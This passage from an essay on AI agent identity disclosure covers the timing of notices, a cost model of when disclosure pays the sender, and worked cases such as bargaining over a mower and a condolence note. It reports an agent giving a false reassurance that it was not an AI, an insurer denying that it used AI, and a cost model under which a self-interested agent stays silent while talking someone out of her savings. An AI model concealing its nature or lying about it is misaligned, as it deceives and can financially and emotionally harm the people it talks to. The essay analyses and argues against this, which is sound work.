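*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that agents identify themselves and their principals to the platforms they use. It makes an exception for things a person could do anonymously, such as reading a public web page. In those cases, the agent could show that somebody had authorised it without saying who. Otherwise, people who used an agent to read about an illness would lose privacy they would have kept by reading the page themselves.

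Both proposals mainly help organisations whose computers can check credentials, but Ruth has only a text message. Her phone could check the credential and display "AI agent for Tom Reed" above the conversation, much as it displays a caller's name. A name shown without that check wouldn't be enough. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that if an impostor can fake an agent's identity, the person on the other end can't tell which system she is dealing with.

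### Four moments to disclose

An agent could say that it is an AI in its first message, when someone asks, before the other party commits to anything, or afterwards. The later it does so, the less the other party can do with the information.

| Moment | What the counterpart can still do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| First message | Leave, say less or bargain differently | Some people leave an AI that would have helped them |
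| When asked | Get a true answer to a suspicion | No help to people who suspect nothing |
| Before a commitment | Refuse or change the terms | Can't take back time or confidences |
| Afterwards | Complain, and sometimes withdraw | The decision has already been made |

*Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that an AI should always say what it is when asked, even while it is playing a role such as a customer support agent. This lets people who enjoy talking to an AI character stay in the story until they choose to ask. The paper doesn't propose replacing other kinds of notice with disclosure on request, and it acknowledges that people may be unsure what they are talking to until they ask.

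People may never ask whether they are dealing with an AI. In the hidden-incentive study, even people with warnings on their screens challenged the AI's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. People who suspect nothing have even less reason to ask. Requiring an agent to answer truthfully when asked is valuable mainly because it rules out lying. One participant in the week-long WhatsApp study asked whether a partner was an AI and accepted a false reassurance, which this rule would have prevented.

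In sales, disclosure before the customer commits is attractive because the agent can first show that it is useful, and the customer can still refuse. The loan company's experiment suggests that this timing reduces sales, since disclosure at the end of the call, before the customer decided, sold less than disclosure after the decision. Part of that difference may come from customers who refused once they knew, as they were entitled to do.

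It is hard to decide what counts as a commitment. Ruth committed no money during her week with Tom, but she told him about her mother's operation and promised to fill in a questionnaire. A notice just before the questionnaire would have come after she had told him about the operation. In a personal conversation, almost any message can include something the person would have kept back had they known about the AI, so the notice has to come in the first message.

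Telling her afterwards is better than never telling her, because she may still be able to withdraw her data or ask for different terms. But planning to tell her only afterwards is a poor choice, given the results of the CDC and hidden-incentive experiments.

### When does honesty pay the sender?

People and companies that use agents may care mostly about their own costs. Suppose that an upfront label costs the sender c, in lost trust or lost business. Saying nothing costs nothing unless the other side finds out, which happens with probability p and then costs L. The expected cost of silence is p times L, so disclosing pays when

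c < pL

and the break-even chance of discovery is c divided by L. If c is 0.2 and L is 0.7, that is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. The numbers are invented, but the comparison works in the same way for any others.

| Chance of discovery | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper for the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.07 | Silence, by 0.13 |
| 29% | 0.20 | 0.20 | About equal |
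| 50% | 0.20 | 0.35 | Disclosure, by 0.15 |

The break-even chance of exposure, above which an upfront notice loses less trust on average than staying silent, varies widely in practice. In the CDC experiment, an upfront notice lowered trust in the agency by 0.01 points and late exposure lowered it by 0.51, so the break-even chance was about 2%. But the effect of the notice is uncertain. If it lowered trust by 0.17 points, which the data allow, the break-even chance rises to about a third.

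For the insurer that denied using AI, disclosure lowered customers' willingness to renew by 1.02 points and discovery lowered it by 1.11. Disclosure would therefore be better for renewals only if the insurer thought its chance of being caught was above about 92%. Where people object mainly to the AI itself, a sender who thinks only of sales has little reason to disclose it without a legal requirement or a sense of moral duty.

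The chance of discovery also grows with time and the number of conversations. If Ruth has a 5% chance each day of finding out about Tom, her chance over seven days is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, which is just past the break-even point in the invented example. If a company runs the same agent in 100 conversations, each with a 1% chance of a discovery that makes the news, the chance of at least one such discovery is 63%. A company that uses an agent every day should therefore expect to be found out, though someone who uses one only once may not be.

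The rule leaves out the counterpart's interest. If there is no chance of discovery, an agent following it always stays silent, even when it is talking someone out of her savings. Even if Ruth never finds out, not knowing can harm her, because she may pay too much or spend her evenings on a friend she would not have chosen had she known.

Money the sender loses through disclosure may go to somebody else. Players labelled as AI earned about 18% less in the group bargaining game, but some of that money presumably went to the people they bargained with. If Tom gets $10 less for his mower because Ruth knows about his agent, Ruth pays $10 less. In the cooperation games, by contrast, a label could leave both sides worse off, which is a more serious objection to disclosure.

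Discovery also makes people more suspicious of everyone else, including people who have never used an AI, and the sender pays almost none of that cost. If h is what silence costs the counterpart and s is what each discovery costs other people, a sender who cared about everyone would disclose when

c < pL + h + ps

In the 10% row of the table, silence leaves the sender 0.13 better off. If silence harms Ruth by 0.1, and a discovery makes her trust ten other correspondents less, which harms each of them by 0.05, then s is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.07 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.22. That is more than 0.2, so disclosure is the better choice. Nobody has measured h or s, and it is debatable whether one person's trust and another's wasted evenings can be added up. But leaving them out treats them as zero, which is surely wrong.

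### A meeting, a price and a condolence note

If Tom's agent writes to Ruth to arrange a meeting, he loses very little by having it say that it is an AI. Ruth wants a time that suits them both, and an AI can find one as well as Tom can. A line such as "I'm the AI assistant that manages Tom's calendar" in the first message is enough to identify the AI and the person it acts for. Ruth would also benefit from knowing whether the agent can confirm a time itself, because otherwise she may turn down something else for a meeting that Tom then moves.

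Whether anyone reads the messages matters more than it seems, because people often give reasons when they can't make a proposed date. If Ruth writes that she has a hospital appointment on Tuesday, she may want Tom to know, or she may very much want to keep it from him.

Bargaining over a price is a harder case, because labeling the agent as AI may cost Tom money. Hidden agents also don't always harm the other side. In *Choose Your Agent*, AI delegates raised the gains of players who weren't using AI by 21.6%. Tom could argue that a label would only spoil a deal that was good for both sides.

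But he can't be sure of that in advance, and some of the money he would be risking is Ruth's. The agent should identify itself and Tom before anyone names a price, and should say whether it can close the deal. It needn't reveal the lowest price he would take, since nobody expects that from a human seller, or say that he wants a high price, which is obvious. It should state its aim when it appears to be on Ruth's side, for example when it recommends one of several mowers and earns a commission on one of them. The credence-goods experiment suggests that customers make good use of this kind of information.

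Suppose that Ruth's mother dies and Tom's agent, which monitors his messages for such news, sends condolences in his name. A label would ruin the note, because "Tom's AI assistant is sorry for your loss" would mean almost nothing to Ruth and might even insult her. In the rule, c is then nearly as large as L. If c is 0.65 and L is 0.7, disclosing is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is above 93%.

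Tom would do better to have the agent tell him the news and then write to Ruth himself. The rule compares only labelling the note with hiding the AI, so it doesn't justify the agent keeping quiet. An agent shouldn't send a message that loses nearly all its value once the recipient knows who sent it. Tom might still ask a chatbot how to phrase a difficult sentence, because Ruth wants to know that he thought of her, and getting help with the wording doesn't change that.

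### Should agents always identify themselves?

People who want a universal disclosure rule can point out that nobody knows at the start which conversations will matter. Ruth's conversation began with tomato plants. An agent that waited to disclose until the subject was serious would have to notice when she began to confide in it, and by then she would already have confided something. A universal rule also takes the decision away from the principal, who has an interest in keeping quiet.

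People may be less scrupulous when they act through software. In an experiment described in *We're more willing to use deceptive tactics* (Young, 2020), 741 people imagined an important negotiation. Those who imagined programming a bot to negotiate for them endorsed more deceptive tactics, such as faking anger to win concessions, than those who imagined negotiating themselves. The negotiation was imaginary and the experiment predates modern chatbots, so it is weak evidence about what people do with agents now, but it is a reason not to leave disclosure to each user's instructions.

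Disclosure notices should be short, because people who see labels all day may stop noticing the ones that matter. This banner blindness is the usual objection to them, but it doesn't justify leaving the notice out. "AI agent for Tom Reed" takes a second to read, and someone who already knew loses only that second.

Others would require a notice only when the stakes are high or the conversation is intimate. They can fairly say that a truck driver who hangs up because of a notice may lose a job. On this view, disclosure is meant to protect people, so we shouldn't require it where there is nothing to protect them from.

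Stakes are a poor guide to whether an agent should disclose that it is an AI, because they depend on the recipient, whom the sender often knows little about. A $90 mower may be a trivial purchase for one buyer and a week's food money for another. Senders would also tend to judge the stakes in their own favour. A fixed list of uses exempt from disclosure, such as delivery updates, would avoid both problems. Stakes and intimacy are a better guide to how much else an agent should disclose. A calendar agent need only say that it is an AI and whom it represents, while one that gives financial advice should also state its aim and who pays for it.

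Drafting help is different because a person still reads the message, decides that it says what they want to say, sends it, and answers for it afterwards. People have long used dictionaries, secretaries and greeting cards without announcing it, and few people would call a card with a printed verse a lie. Readers tend to mark down writers who admit to using AI, so mandatory notices would fall hardest on people who need help to write at all, such as those working in a second language.

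That defence is weaker when the reader values the message for the effort or feeling behind it, as with Roberta's printed note. It also fails if Tom approves forty messages a day without reading them, because he has then delegated the writing rather than had help with it. A reasonable test is whether he has read the message and would say the same thing to Ruth in person. If so, he doesn't need to routinely disclose the help, though he shouldn't deny it if she asks. If he hasn't read it, the agent is the one talking to her and should have said so in its first message.
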